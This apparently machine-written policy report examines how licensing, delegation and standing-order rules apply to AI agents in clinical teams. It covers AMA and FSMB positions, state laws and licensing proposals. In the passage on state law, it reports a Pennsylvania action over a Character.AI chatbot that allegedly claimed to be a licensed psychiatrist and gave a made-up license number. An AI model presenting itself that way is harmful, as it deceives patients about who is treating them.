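# Scope-of-practice limits for AI agents in clinical teams

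## Licenses, scope of practice and delegation in clinical teams

Scope of practice is the set of clinical tasks that a license holder may lawfully perform, with any conditions on them. In the United States, each state sets these limits by law for each profession, determining who may diagnose an illness, prescribe a drug or give an injection. The rules are based on the assumption that a human does the work. Developers have now built AI agents, which are software that carries out several steps toward a goal and can act in clinical systems as well as advise. An agent can read a patient's chart, draft an order, renew a prescription or pass work to a nurse.

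Lawmakers and the professions therefore have to decide which of these acts an agent may perform without case-by-case review, in which a licensed clinician approves each AI decision before it takes effect. Some want to keep that review for every clinical decision. Others would authorize AI systems task by task, license AI services much as states license health professionals, or rely mainly on federal medical device law. All these approaches borrow from the way doctors, nurses and assistants already divide their work.

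### Practice acts, boards and privileges

Each state has a practice act for every licensed profession, such as medicine, nursing and pharmacy. The act defines the profession's work, prohibits people without a license from doing it, and creates a board. The board licenses applicants who have the required schooling and examination results, writes detailed rules, investigates complaints, and can suspend or revoke a license. Boards exercise their power over license holders. State medical boards regulate the physicians who use an AI tool, not the tool itself, according to *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy document of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB).

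A physician's license covers almost all of medicine. A psychiatrist may legally operate on a knee, but hospitals, insurers and the threat of a malpractice suit prevent it. Every other scope is narrower. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with graduate training who examine patients, diagnose and prescribe. In roughly half the states they do this on their own license, while elsewhere they need a physician's supervision or a written agreement with one. Courts and researchers have examined this difference for decades. Registered nurses assess patients, plan and give nursing care, and administer drugs that someone else has ordered, but they do not prescribe.

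Unlicensed assistants, such as nursing aides, have no legal scope of practice. They wash, feed and move patients and take routine measurements, and anything further depends on what a nurse delegates and the employer's policy allows. *Delegation and Supervision*, a textbook chapter from the Wisconsin Technical College System, lists injections, urinary catheters and wound dressings among the tasks assistants may not perform unless they have advanced training and a written policy permits it. Assistants also may not teach patients, though they may repeat what a nurse has already taught.

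To treat hospital patients, a practitioner needs both a license and privileges, which are the hospital's permission for one named person to do specified kinds of work there. Federal rules govern the process for any hospital that wants Medicare payment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), the governing body first decides, within state law, which categories of practitioner may join the medical staff. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the medical staff to then examine each candidate's credentials, appraise their members periodically, and include criteria for each individual's privileges in their bylaws. The selection criteria are personal, and NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020) gives the federal wording as "individual character, competence, training, experience, and judgment".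 The medical staff rule has the same wording in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2026).

A doctor who treats the hospital's patients by video goes through a similar process, so remote care is still tied to a licensed individual. The hospital may rely on the vetting that the doctor's own hospital has done, but it must report any adverse event from the remote care back to that hospital. The doctor must still hold a license that the patients' state issues or recognizes.

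Under *A-0363* (2011), a tag in the federal guidance for hospital inspectors, all patient care comes from a practitioner with privileges or follows that practitioner's orders. The rule for drugs is stricter. Under the nursing provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the person who signs a drug order must be responsible for the patient's care and have authority to write orders under state law and hospital policy. Influenza and pneumococcal vaccines are exempt. A registered nurse must also supervise and evaluate the nursing care of every patient.

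UK law protects titles such as "registered nurse", and national regulators (the General Medical Council for doctors, the Nursing and Midwifery Council for nurses) keep the registers, but the law reserves relatively few clinical acts to any one profession. A nurse may take on a new procedure once trained and competent in it, if the employer agrees. Medicines are the main exception. A nurse with the full prescribing qualification may prescribe almost any medicine within their competence, anywhere in the country, without a physician's agreement. A nurse without it needs a prescriber's instruction or a standing authority written for the purpose. A British hospital that wanted to give an agent a task would probably spend less time than an American one on lists of reserved acts, and more on its own governance and on medicines law.

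### How a nurse delegates a task

A licensed clinician who delegates a task transfers it to someone else but stays accountable for the outcome. Nursing has unusually detailed procedures for this. The American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) jointly adopted the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), which apply wherever a state's nurse practice act does not address delegation.

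Delegation differs from assignment. An aide who takes a temperature is carrying out an assignment, because aides learn to do that in basic training. A nurse who asks the same aide to give a tube feeding is delegating, because the task is outside an aide's usual role, and the aide needs extra training and a competence check for it. Both differ from a handoff, in which a nurse passes a patient, and responsibility for that patient, to the nurse on the next shift.

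The process starts well before anyone reaches the bedside. The employer names a nurse leader, who decides which tasks nurses may delegate, to whom and in what circumstances, and who puts the answers into a written policy. The policy may be stricter than state law but never looser. The employer trains the people who will receive tasks, keeps their competency tests on file and tests them again from time to time. Only then does the individual nurse, with a particular patient, work through the "five rights" of delegation:

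- Right task. The activity falls within the job description of the person receiving it (the "delegatee") or within the unit's written policies.
- Right circumstance. The patient is stable. If that changes, the delegatee tells the nurse, who reassesses both the patient and the decision to delegate.
- Right person. The nurse, the employer and the delegatee all share the duty of making sure that the delegatee has the skill.
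- Right directions and communication. The nurse gives instructions for this patient (no blood draws from the right arm, say), including what to record and when to report. The delegatee asks questions, agrees to the task, and changes nothing without consulting the nurse.
- Right supervision and evaluation. The nurse monitors the work, stays available to step in, follows up afterwards and evaluates how the patient did.

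A nurse who delegates a task remains accountable for the patient overall, and the delegatee is accountable for carrying out the task correctly. Separate rules determine legal liability for delegated acts. A delegatee who feels unprepared should refuse the task, and one who accepts it may not pass it to someone else.

ANA and NCSBN do not allow nurses to delegate any activity that calls for clinical reasoning, nursing judgment or critical decision making. They give little reason for this beyond saying that the nurse at the point of care is best placed to assess the patient's needs, but the rest of the scheme depends on it. The nurse is accountable because the nurse decides whether the patient is stable, whether the task suits the case, and whether the result is acceptable. If an aide made those decisions, the nurse would be answering for choices that no licensed person had made.

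Assessment is also reserved for registered nurses, largely through state law. An aide may measure a patient's blood pressure, but working out what the reading means for that patient is a registered nurse's job. A nursing bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines a comprehensive nursing assessment as a registered nurse's ongoing gathering of information about a patient's physical, psychological, social and spiritual condition, and as the first step in the plan of care. The ANA has since extended this concern to AI. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the association counts the erosion of professional judgment among the technology's main risks to patients.

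### Acting on an order written in advance

A standing order is a written order, approved in advance, that lets staff act when stated conditions are met, so nurses don't have to wait for a doctor before every treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, confirmed in the Federal Register (2012) that hospitals may use standing orders. Medical staff, nursing and pharmacy must all approve each order, and it must be based on nationally recognized, evidence-based guidelines.

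CMS's manual for hospital inspectors gives the remaining requirements under the tag *A-0457* (2013). Each order must state the criteria for starting it, such as a diagnosis or a clinical situation. The three approving groups review it regularly, and a yearly review is enough. They check for preventable harm to patients and for staff who have departed from the protocol. A nurse who starts the order for a patient enters it in the record at once or as soon as possible. A practitioner responsible for that patient later authenticates it, and may cancel it or refuse to authenticate it if it was not medically necessary.

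The manual also distinguishes standing orders from menus, which look much the same on a screen. Many order sets are only menus, or lists of treatments from which a doctor builds an order for one patient. CMS does not count a menu as a standing order if no treatment on it can begin until the doctor has created the order. If hospital policy lets a nurse start treatment before then, the full requirements for standing orders apply, whatever the hospital calls the document. The manual gives the example of a protocol for nurse-initiated potassium replacement within a larger menu.

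A hospital may never use a standing order if starting it would require staff who lack authority to write orders to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Position Statements* also require the nurse to make sure that the order does not call for independent medical judgment. The doctors, nurses and pharmacists who approve the order make the medical judgments in advance for a class of patients, and the nurse identifies which patients belong to that class.

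Collaborative practice agreements give more discretion to the person who acts. In these agreements, a physician lets another professional perform named clinical functions. A common type covers pharmacists who manage warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose varies widely between patients. The physician diagnoses the clotting problem and refers the patient to the pharmacist, who orders the blood tests and uses their own judgment to adjust the dose within the agreed limits. Some states require such an agreement before a nurse practitioner may practice or prescribe.

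### Supervision that loosens with experience

Medical residency shows how a profession can grant independence gradually. A resident has a medical degree but is still learning a specialty, and works under an attending physician who has completed that training. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programs, recognizes three levels of supervision. In direct supervision, the supervisor is in the room or watches by video link. In indirect supervision, the supervisor is elsewhere but immediately available to guide the resident and to switch to direct supervision if needed. In oversight, the loosest level, the supervisor reviews the care after the resident has given it.

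A resident moves through these levels separately for each task. The same resident may prescribe routine fluids under oversight but need the attending present for a first central line. Supervisors come to trust a resident with a task by watching the resident handle many cases, and that trust depends partly on whether the resident knows when to call for help. CMS also gives residents more discretion than nurses under standing orders. Because residents are physicians, *A-0457* does not require specific criteria for them to start a standing order, though a state or hospital may be stricter.

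### What makes software an agent

Computers have advised clinicians since the 1970s. Clinical decision support software gives a clinician information or recommendations, such as a drug interaction warning or a sepsis risk score, and leaves the action to the clinician. An agent also acts. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with pneumonia. A chatbot can answer a question about the usual hospital treatment, while an agent can calculate a particular patient's risk scores, look for allergies and drug interactions, check earlier cultures and local patterns of antibiotic resistance, and then queue the antibiotic orders for a physician to sign.

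*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and found that writers use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" inconsistently. It defines an agent as an autonomous computational entity that perceives its environment, interprets a task, selects actions and pursues an objective, and it reserves "agentic AI" for the whole workflow of one or more agents. It distinguishes agents from older systems that work autonomously but do one fixed job by one fixed path, such as software that detects diabetic eye disease in primary care without a specialist. Whether a system is an agent therefore doesn't determine whether it operates without a clinician's review, and an agent that plans a long chain of steps may still need a clinician's signature at the end.

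In practice, an AI agent's scope depends largely on its permissions in the record system. Record systems commonly exchange data through a standard called FHIR, which lets software send requests to read or create data. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents in a simulated record system, allows both. Agents can read laboratory results, medication orders and clinical notes, and can create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. If the same model could only read data, it would serve as decision support.

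### Rules written for persons

An AI agent with permission to create orders does work that practice acts reserve for license holders. Licensing boards discipline clinicians by threatening their livelihoods, but software has no license or livelihood to lose, so a board can discipline only the clinician who used it. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) accordingly treats the physician as ultimately responsible for the use of AI. This works fairly well when a physician reviews each output, but it is harder to apply when an agent acts overnight without a physician's review.

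A second difficulty is that a hospital can run many copies of the same agent. Hospitals grant privileges to individuals after colleagues have examined their records. If one agent runs on forty wards, a mistake in how it interprets kidney function would recur on all forty, whereas a careless doctor's errors affect only that doctor's patients. Copying also makes testing more useful, because a test of one copy is informative about every other copy with the same version and settings, while a hospital learns little about one nurse by examining another.

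Competence files and periodic appraisals suit people, whose abilities mostly change slowly. But a vendor can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight, leaving a file that describes a system no longer in use. Jiang and colleagues note that hospitals have their own record configurations and lists of preferred drugs, so good results at one site may not carry over to another.

Delegation rules fit AI agents no better. A person who receives a task from a nurse must be competent to do it, accept it, refuse it when unprepared, and not pass it on. An agent can say that it accepts a task, but it is unclear what that would commit it to. The ban on passing tasks on would also rule out a common design in which one agent splits a job among several specialized ones. The tasks that make agents attractive, such as weighing a laboratory result against a drug list, are also close to the judgment that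 ANA and NCSBN say a nurse cannot delegate to anyone.

Slides titled *AI in Clinical Medicine* on a Utah government website list three gaps: no regulatory category for AI systems that behave like supervised or semi-autonomous practitioners, no framework for their competency, scope or oversight, and no standard way to report their near misses.

### A low potassium at night

For example, a patient on a general ward might have a potassium result of 3.1 millimoles per liter at two in the morning. Most laboratories put the lower limit of normal near 3.5. Low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and so can the high potassium that follows an overdose of the replacement. An agent with access to the patient's record begins responding to the result.

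The agent reads the result, which requires no clinical license. A hospital may give software access to its records under privacy law and its own policies. The night nurse and the doctor on call may also read the result as part of caring for the patient. The nurse remains responsible for noticing that the result is abnormal, whether or not the agent has flagged it.

Next it checks kidney function and current drugs. Failing kidneys clear potassium slowly, and some blood pressure drugs raise potassium levels, so the usual dose can be dangerous in these patients. An agent may retrieve the creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and the drug list, because that is clerical work. Deciding that replacement is safe for this patient is medical judgment, which belongs to a physician, or to a nurse practitioner within their scope and privileges. A pharmacist may review the decision. If the hospital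 has a standing order for potassium, the nurse may compare the creatinine with the order's cutoff. An agent may make the same comparison and show the nurse the result, subject to any federal device rules that apply to the software.

The agent drafts an order. Jiang and colleagues' 300 test tasks include almost exactly this one, in which the agent must check the latest potassium and, if it is below the threshold, order 10 milliequivalents by mouth for every 0.1 below it, aiming for 3.5. For this patient the dose is (3.5 − 3.1) ÷ 0.1 × 10, or 40 milliequivalents. The task includes no check of kidney function, which is acceptable when testing whether software can follow instructions but would be a serious omission on a ward. Drafting needs no clinical authority if the draft has no effect until someone signs it. Such a draft resembles the menus that CMS excludes from its rules on standing orders.

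Present law bars the agent from placing the order, or at least does not clearly permit it. The doctor on call, often a resident under indirect supervision or oversight, can sign the order, as can a nurse practitioner with the right privileges. Alternatively, the nurse can start the potassium standing order, and a practitioner responsible for the patient authenticates it afterwards. An agent cannot sign the order because it is not a practitioner with authority to write orders. Whether it could start the standing order is less certain. A hospital might argue that its clinicians made the medical decision when they approved the protocol, and that the agent merely recognizes a patient who meets the criteria. However, *A-0457* describes a nurse or other authorized personnel starting the order, wording that refers to staff. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 77* is more explicit about who may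 receive orders. It allows hospital practitioners to give medication orders only to licensed, registered or certified professionals whom the law authorizes to administer or dispense the treatment. The cautious design is for the agent to find the patient and fill in the form, and for the nurse to start the order.

An agent may message a nurse about giving a patient potassium, since any system may send a message and hospitals already rely on automatic alerts. But the message is not an order, and the agent is not delegating the task, because only a licensed nurse or other clinician with that authority can delegate. The nurse gives the potassium under a practitioner's order or a valid standing order, after checking the patient and the dose. If the patient is vomiting or the order looks wrong, the nurse should hold the drug and call the doctor, whatever the agent has written.

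Last, the agent books a repeat test for six in the morning. A ward clerk could schedule the blood draw, but the test itself requires an order. A practitioner can sign one or, most simply, the potassium protocol can include the repeat test. The American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) confirms that hospitals may use protocol orders for common tests, but warns that Medicare pays only if the record links each test to an authorized treating clinician and shows why that patient needed it.

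If the potassium is still 3.1 but the creatinine has doubled since yesterday, the patient no longer meets the protocol's criteria, assuming it excludes patients with failing kidneys, as a careful one would. The nurse then has no authority to start the order and neither, on any reading, does the agent. Somebody has to work out why the kidneys are failing, whether to give a smaller dose or none, and which drugs to stop. The agent can show the two creatinine values side by side and page the doctor on call.

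## The case for keeping every clinical decision with a licensed person

Many organizations of doctors and nurses want a licensed person to make every clinical decision. They would let AI read the chart, flag a dangerous result and propose a treatment, but nothing would happen to the patient until that person decided. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organization in the United States, adopted this position as policy in June 2026 and again in November. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) had published a milder version in 2024. Nursing associations and unions have their own versions, and the groups disagree about who the licensed person has to be.

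### What the AMA wants

Physicians and medical students set AMA policy by voting on resolutions in its House of Delegates. In March 2026, the physician Tyroch proposed a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), asking the AMA to draft model laws declaring that AI may not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care. Tyroch also sought to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". The resolution was a reaction to a Utah pilot in which software renews prescriptions, a bill in Congress on letting AI prescribe, and a model bill for autonomous AI providers from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group.

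By the June meeting the delegates had three such resolutions before them. The reference committee recommended replacing all three with a single text (AMA, *Final Report of Reference Committee B*, 2026). On June 9 the House passed a resolution, quoted in *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), that commits the AMA to lobby for laws on how doctors use AI tools. The tools would have to fit into a physician-led team, work "at the direction of the treating physician", and have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. In November the AMA announced a licensing policy in an article whose headline gives "Not AI" as the answer to who can be licensed as a physician. An accompanying press release distinguishes AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine.

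An older AMA policy, which Tyroch reprints, requires a "qualified human" to take part in a decision that AI has influenced. This person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. A nurse practitioner would not count, even in a state where they prescribe on their own license. The more harm a decision could do, the earlier in the patient's care the physician should step in.

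The same policy leaves more room for autonomous AI than the headlines suggest. It calls for a physician in the loop "with few exceptions". It also requires developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment to accept liability when those systems fail, which suggests the AMA could find some of these systems acceptable. The AMA's October framework for agents seems to go further, since under it AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*).

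### Judgment, and the checkup inside a renewal

Software does well at general medical knowledge, such as which drug suits which condition and at what dose. The argument from judgment is about applying that knowledge to a particular patient. The AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) accepts that AI can generate information and find patterns, but leaves physicians to balance competing risks and make decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances and goals. Some of the information they need for this is missing from the record. For example, a patient may have stopped a drug that caused dizziness without telling anyone, or may fear another bleed more than a stroke.

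Supporters of this view think that even routine tasks involve clinical decisions, and their best example is prescription renewal. Tanner (2026) explains in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a renewal, unlike a refill, generally needs new authorization from a prescriber. Utah's Medical Licensing Board objected to the state's renewal pilot in April 2026, arguing that renewals require clinical reassessment. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, a group that works with states on consistent rules, told Tanner that renewals are a relatively low-risk use of AI, but that an abnormal laboratory value might mean a clinician should change or stop the drug.

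Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for six years and asks for another ninety days' supply. The drug, the dose and the diagnosis are the same as last time. But lisinopril can injure a fetus, and if she is now pregnant, she needs a different drug. A doctor who approves the request as routine will miss this, and so will an agent that checks only whether the new prescription matches the old one.

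An agent could also ask about pregnancy every time, which a doctor rushing through forty renewals may not do. A language model can also generate questions that its designers never listed. The example therefore shows that a renewal needs a real assessment, but it supports reserving that assessment for people only if they do it better than an agent and still do it properly when the software has already filled in the form. Much of the case for sign-off depends on how often reviewing clinicians catch AI errors, which researchers have tested.

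A related argument is that doctors lose skill when AI makes decisions for them, which would matter even if AI made fewer mistakes than they do. The FSMB lists skill loss, misdiagnosis and dependence among the harms of relying too heavily on AI. The AMA's August framework makes physicians responsible for preserving the independent expertise that oversight requires. Someone has to take over when the system fails or meets a patient it can't handle, and a doctor who has never managed low potassium without help is poorly prepared to do so. Requiring sign-off doesn't fully solve this problem, because a resident who approves forty drafts a night gets little practice at deciding. Maintaining the skill would probably take training time with the AI switched off.

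### Someone who has to answer for the decision

A medical board can require a doctor to explain a clinical decision, and the FSMB bases its guidance on this power. Under the guidance, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to explain why, and one who departs from it should document the reason. Following a recommendation without any rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The FSMB considers it a violation of professional duty to apply no human judgment to an AI output.

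The FSMB would let physicians use AI systems that are too complex for anyone to trace how they reached an answer. The physician should still be able to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the system got there and explain why acting on the answer meets the standard of care. Boards should also apply more scrutiny as a tool's work comes closer to practicing medicine, so relying on software to choose treatments should draw more scrutiny than using it to book appointments.

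The argument is that a doctor who could lose their license has a reason to check a decision before signing it, and that an injured patient has a named person to complain about. An autonomous agent provides neither safeguard. But a person can be accountable for a decision without having much control over it. If a hospital expects a doctor to approve two hundred AI-written drafts a shift, the doctor will be held responsible for errors they had no time to find.

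The standing AMA policy in Tyroch's resolution would shield physicians who had no reason to know of a problem with an AI tool, and would put liability on any institution whose mandate to use the tool kept them from reducing the risk. These protections are reasonable, but both weaken the claim that a physician's signature gives the patient someone who will answer for the decision. A recent AMA brief on liability also calls for clear accountability. The FSMB is stricter than the AMA and would hold the physician accountable for any harm from using AI.

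The FSMB is also less strict than the AMA in some ways. It wants AI to enhance human judgment and "generally not replace" it. It warns medical boards against regulating anything outside their purview. It also considers ignoring useful AI a risk, because a doctor who underrates it may give patients worse care than they could have had.

### The relationship with the patient

The AMA's August framework lists trust first among physicians' five enduring responsibilities. Patients now consult AI before, during and between appointments, and the AMA wants a physician they trust to help them interpret its answers and decide what to do. The FSMB similarly describes informed consent as a meaningful dialogue, more than a list of AI-generated risks and benefits. A physician should be able to explain the diagnosis and the options without the software, and tell patients when and how AI plays a part in their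 care.

The argument that patients need a relationship with their clinician is persuasive for some decisions and weak for others. A patient choosing between surgery and radiation for cancer may well need a person who will still be there in six months. But a patient whose potassium is low at two in the morning is probably asleep, and may never meet the resident who signs the order. The relationship is a good reason to keep people in charge of conversations and hard choices, but a much weaker reason to have them approve every routine order.

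### What nurses' organizations say

The ANA's general position, set out in *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022), is that AI adds to a nurse's knowledge and skill but never replaces them, and that nurses stay accountable for their practice even when the technology fails. This is consistent with the national guidelines' ban on delegating nursing judgment. It fits less well with the AMA's definition of a qualified human, which doesn't include the nurse's own assessment, though nurses' organizations want that assessment to count.

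National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, worries more about employers. Its statement of AI principles for nurses and patients includes a right to exercise professional judgment and a right to receive care from a person. The union fears that hospitals will use software to justify having fewer nurses, or will pressure nurses to follow a score that doesn't match the patient's condition. In its 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses and members, 60 percent disagreed that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. A union's survey of nurses and its own members is weak evidence about the technology, but it does show why a promise of human oversight may not reassure the nurses who would provide it. Even if nurses are allowed to override an agent, they need the time and backing to do it.

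### What states have put into law

States have considered many health AI bills and passed few. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counts over 280 bills introduced in 2026 and 33 signed into law, across 22 states. Tanner dates these totals to the end of July. Estimates of growth vary by source. Lattof's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026) counts 15 bills in 2023 and 168 in 2025, while the AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) counts more than 250 by August 2025. Measured against the AMA's figure, the number of bills has grown only modestly since then.

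Most of the laws that reserve work for humans concern mental health. Illinois led with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. Under the act, nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, such as scheduling and notes, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt.

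The Illinois ban on therapeutic conversation by AI is stricter than a requirement for case-by-case review, because a therapist can't make the conversation legal by reading the transcript afterwards. The ban makes sense if the relationship between therapist and client is part of the treatment, as many therapists believe. However, it has no exception for a therapy chatbot that turns out to work.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, in force since July 2025, restricts the use of AI in mental health care. Companies may not offer an AI system programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, or claim that their system can provide such care. Licensed clinicians may not use AI to deliver care directly to patients, but they may use it for administrative work. Fines reach $15,000. The law also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counselors,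 psychologists and social workers.

Colorado and Maine followed Illinois in 2026. Maine's governor signed its law in April, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Manatt Health reports that Maine's law took effect on July 29 and Colorado's on August 12. In both states, therapists remain responsible for everything the AI produces, and the AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Colorado also bars insurers from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system performs. Vermont's looser law, in effect since June 17, lets mental health professionals use AI within their scope of practice if they review and approve the services, and it allows for formal research studies.

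The second area is insurance, where California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and the treating clinician's recommendation. The ban doesn't cover approvals, so it protects patients mainly against wrongful limits on care. It also doesn't apply when large employers insure their own workers, because federal law governs those plans. In 2026 Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota also prohibited insurers from relying on AI alone for adverse decisions. In June the AMA went further, asking for review by a physician with the right expertise, disclosure of the logic behind each denial, and audits every year and after any significant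 change to the model.

Other laws restrict how AI can be presented to the public. Oregon's House Bill 2748, in force since January 2026, bars nonhuman entities from using several nursing titles, including registered nurse and nurse practitioner. California's Assembly Bill 489, which took effect the same month, is broader. It bars developers and deployers from using words, letters or design features that suggest a licensed person is providing the AI's advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the state's licensing boards can pursue the company. Six of the chatbot laws that states passed in 2026 contain a narrower rule against bots that present themselves as mental health professionals.

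Title laws restrict less than they may appear to. An agent that uses the title "ward assistant" can comply with Oregon's law while doing most of a nurse's thinking, and only the nurse practice act would then restrict it.

In May 2026, Pennsylvania took action against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania license number. The state argues that the company itself practiced medicine without a license. It is seeking an order to stop the conduct, and under the Medical Practice Act it doesn't have to show that a patient was hurt. No court had ruled on the claim when Manatt Health described the case. A win could give other states a way to pursue AI companies under laws they already have. However, the false license number makes this an easier case than most, and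 a ruling might offer little guidance on an agent that openly identifies itself as software.

None of the 2026 laws that Manatt Health describes adopts the AMA's general rule that a physician must direct all clinical AI. Outside therapy and insurance, the AMA's position still depends mostly on practice acts that legislators wrote with human clinicians in mind.

### Shortages and incomes

If a licensed person must approve every decision, the amount of care is limited by how many decisions those people can approve. Tanner notes that patients may struggle to see a clinician just to renew a prescription, especially where clinicians are scarce. Critics add that the rule guarantees work for the people who give the approvals. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman likewise argued that medical licensing itself raises doctors' incomes by keeping competitors out, and he described the American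 Medical Association as perhaps the strongest trade union in the country.

The AMA's record partly supports the critics. At the same June meeting, the delegates kept a policy of vigorously opposing unsupervised practice by advanced practice nurses in the veterans' health system, so they object to more than machines. State billing laws also tend to favor doctors. Indiana and Illinois passed laws in 2026 requiring physician oversight when an insurer's AI moves a doctor's claim to a cheaper billing code, but Manatt Health found only one state with a bill aimed at AI that inflates doctors' claims.

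The AMA replies that its aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". In its August framework, it expects technology to redistribute clinical work among doctors, other professionals, patients and software, with physicians helping to decide how. The FSMB points out that AI can take over much of the clerical work and let doctors focus on patients, which would ease a shortage without letting software make decisions. Supporters can also point to a lack of agreed standards. Anderson asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and answered that nobody knows. Until standards are agreed, supporters would rather have a clinician check each decision than learn the error rate from mistakes that affect patients.

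Doctors' financial interest doesn't make their safety argument wrong, though the AMA's insistence on a physician, even where nurse practitioners already prescribe independently, is harder to explain by safety alone. The reply about access is incomplete, because sign-off can relieve a shortage only where the draft saves real work and the doctor still has time to think about the patient. A review that takes as long as the original work saves no time, and a five-second review can't include the reassessment that was the reason for requiring it.

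Under this view, the agent could read the patient's potassium result of 3.1, check the creatinine and the drug list, draft the order for 40 milliequivalents and page the doctor on call. The nurse would give no potassium until the doctor signed the order, unless the nurse checked the patient and started the hospital's potassium standing order.

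## The case for authorizing AI systems task by task

Several health policy researchers favor lifting the clinician sign-off requirement one task at a time, so that clinicians' time no longer limits how much care AI can give. Under task authorization, an AI system has permission to perform a defined clinical function in a defined setting, without a license to practice medicine. At one clinic, an agent might adjust blood pressure drugs on its own but still need a doctor's signature for antibiotics. Its developer would first have to show that the agent does the task well, and a regulator could later withdraw the permission.

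The idea predates today's agents. The Regulatory Review's *Doctors or Devices?* (2018) describes law professor Jane Bambauer's suggestion that regulators consider treating medical AI much as they treat human professionals. Two articles in the JAMA family of medical journals have since developed procedures from this comparison, and the AMA published a framework with a similar principle in October 2026. None of these three documents goes as far as model bills such as ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, which would make AI services a new class of health care provider.

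### A residency for software

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, but a generative model can perform many different tasks. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, nobody is clearly accountable to the regulator when one company builds the model, another fine-tunes it and a third adds plug-ins. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) reports Bressman and colleagues' conclusion that general-purpose language models already in clinical use probably meet the definition of a medical device but remain largely unregulated.

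Bressman and colleagues would replace the single approval with stages modeled on a clinician's career. The developer would first put the system through national board examinations written for AI, where it must demonstrate predefined competencies. The system would then enter a supervised pilot in an "implementation center", an accredited health system with AI expertise that does for software what a teaching hospital does for residents. The resulting license would specify which functions the system may perform, on which patients, and how much supervision each function needs. It might cover reading chest X-rays of adults but not of children, with a radiologist confirming every abnormal film.

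A hospital then decides which of the system's licensed functions to allow on its wards, much as it grants privileges to doctors. Its AI governance committee tracks local quality measures and can revoke a privilege or switch the model off if results fall below a threshold.

Every year the system repeats an updated set of benchmarks for each competency. The licensing board reviews its clinical performance annually and also receives complaints. The board can put a system on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the license, and it keeps a public database of disciplined models. Liability depends on how independently the system works. The supervising clinician and the institution are liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer becomes liable where the system works with more autonomy.

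Ideally, a new federal digital licensing board would run this. The FDA could keep its premarket assessments, so that developers wouldn't have to apply to fifty states. State medical boards could take on continuing oversight and discipline, a new power over software for them, while a federal body harmonized their standards. Bressman and colleagues think unsettled federal policy leaves room for such a change. Pearson quotes their hope for "a more agile, forward-thinking approach" in *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*.

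### From application to renewal at a rural clinic

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel followed with a proposal in JAMA in April 2026. In its opening, which Hodges (2026) reproduces in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, they argue that the shortage of clinicians creates an urgent demand for agents that make care decisions without case-by-case review, but that existing rules are a poor fit because these agents adapt.

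In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman argued that using AI to help existing clinicians see more patients can't close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians still limits the gain and heavier patient loads worsen burnout. By this argument, only agents that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision would expand capacity. That somewhat overstates the difference, since a doctor who needs half as long for each patient can see about twice as many, although this doesn't help a clinic that has no doctors.

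Bergman's example is a rural federally qualified health center (a federally supported clinic for underserved patients) that has lost most or all of its physicians. The license would cover one specific AI model, which would provide primary care there. Before it treats anyone, the model must score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and on any relevant specialty board exams. This is a stricter requirement than doctors face, because most people who score below the median still pass.

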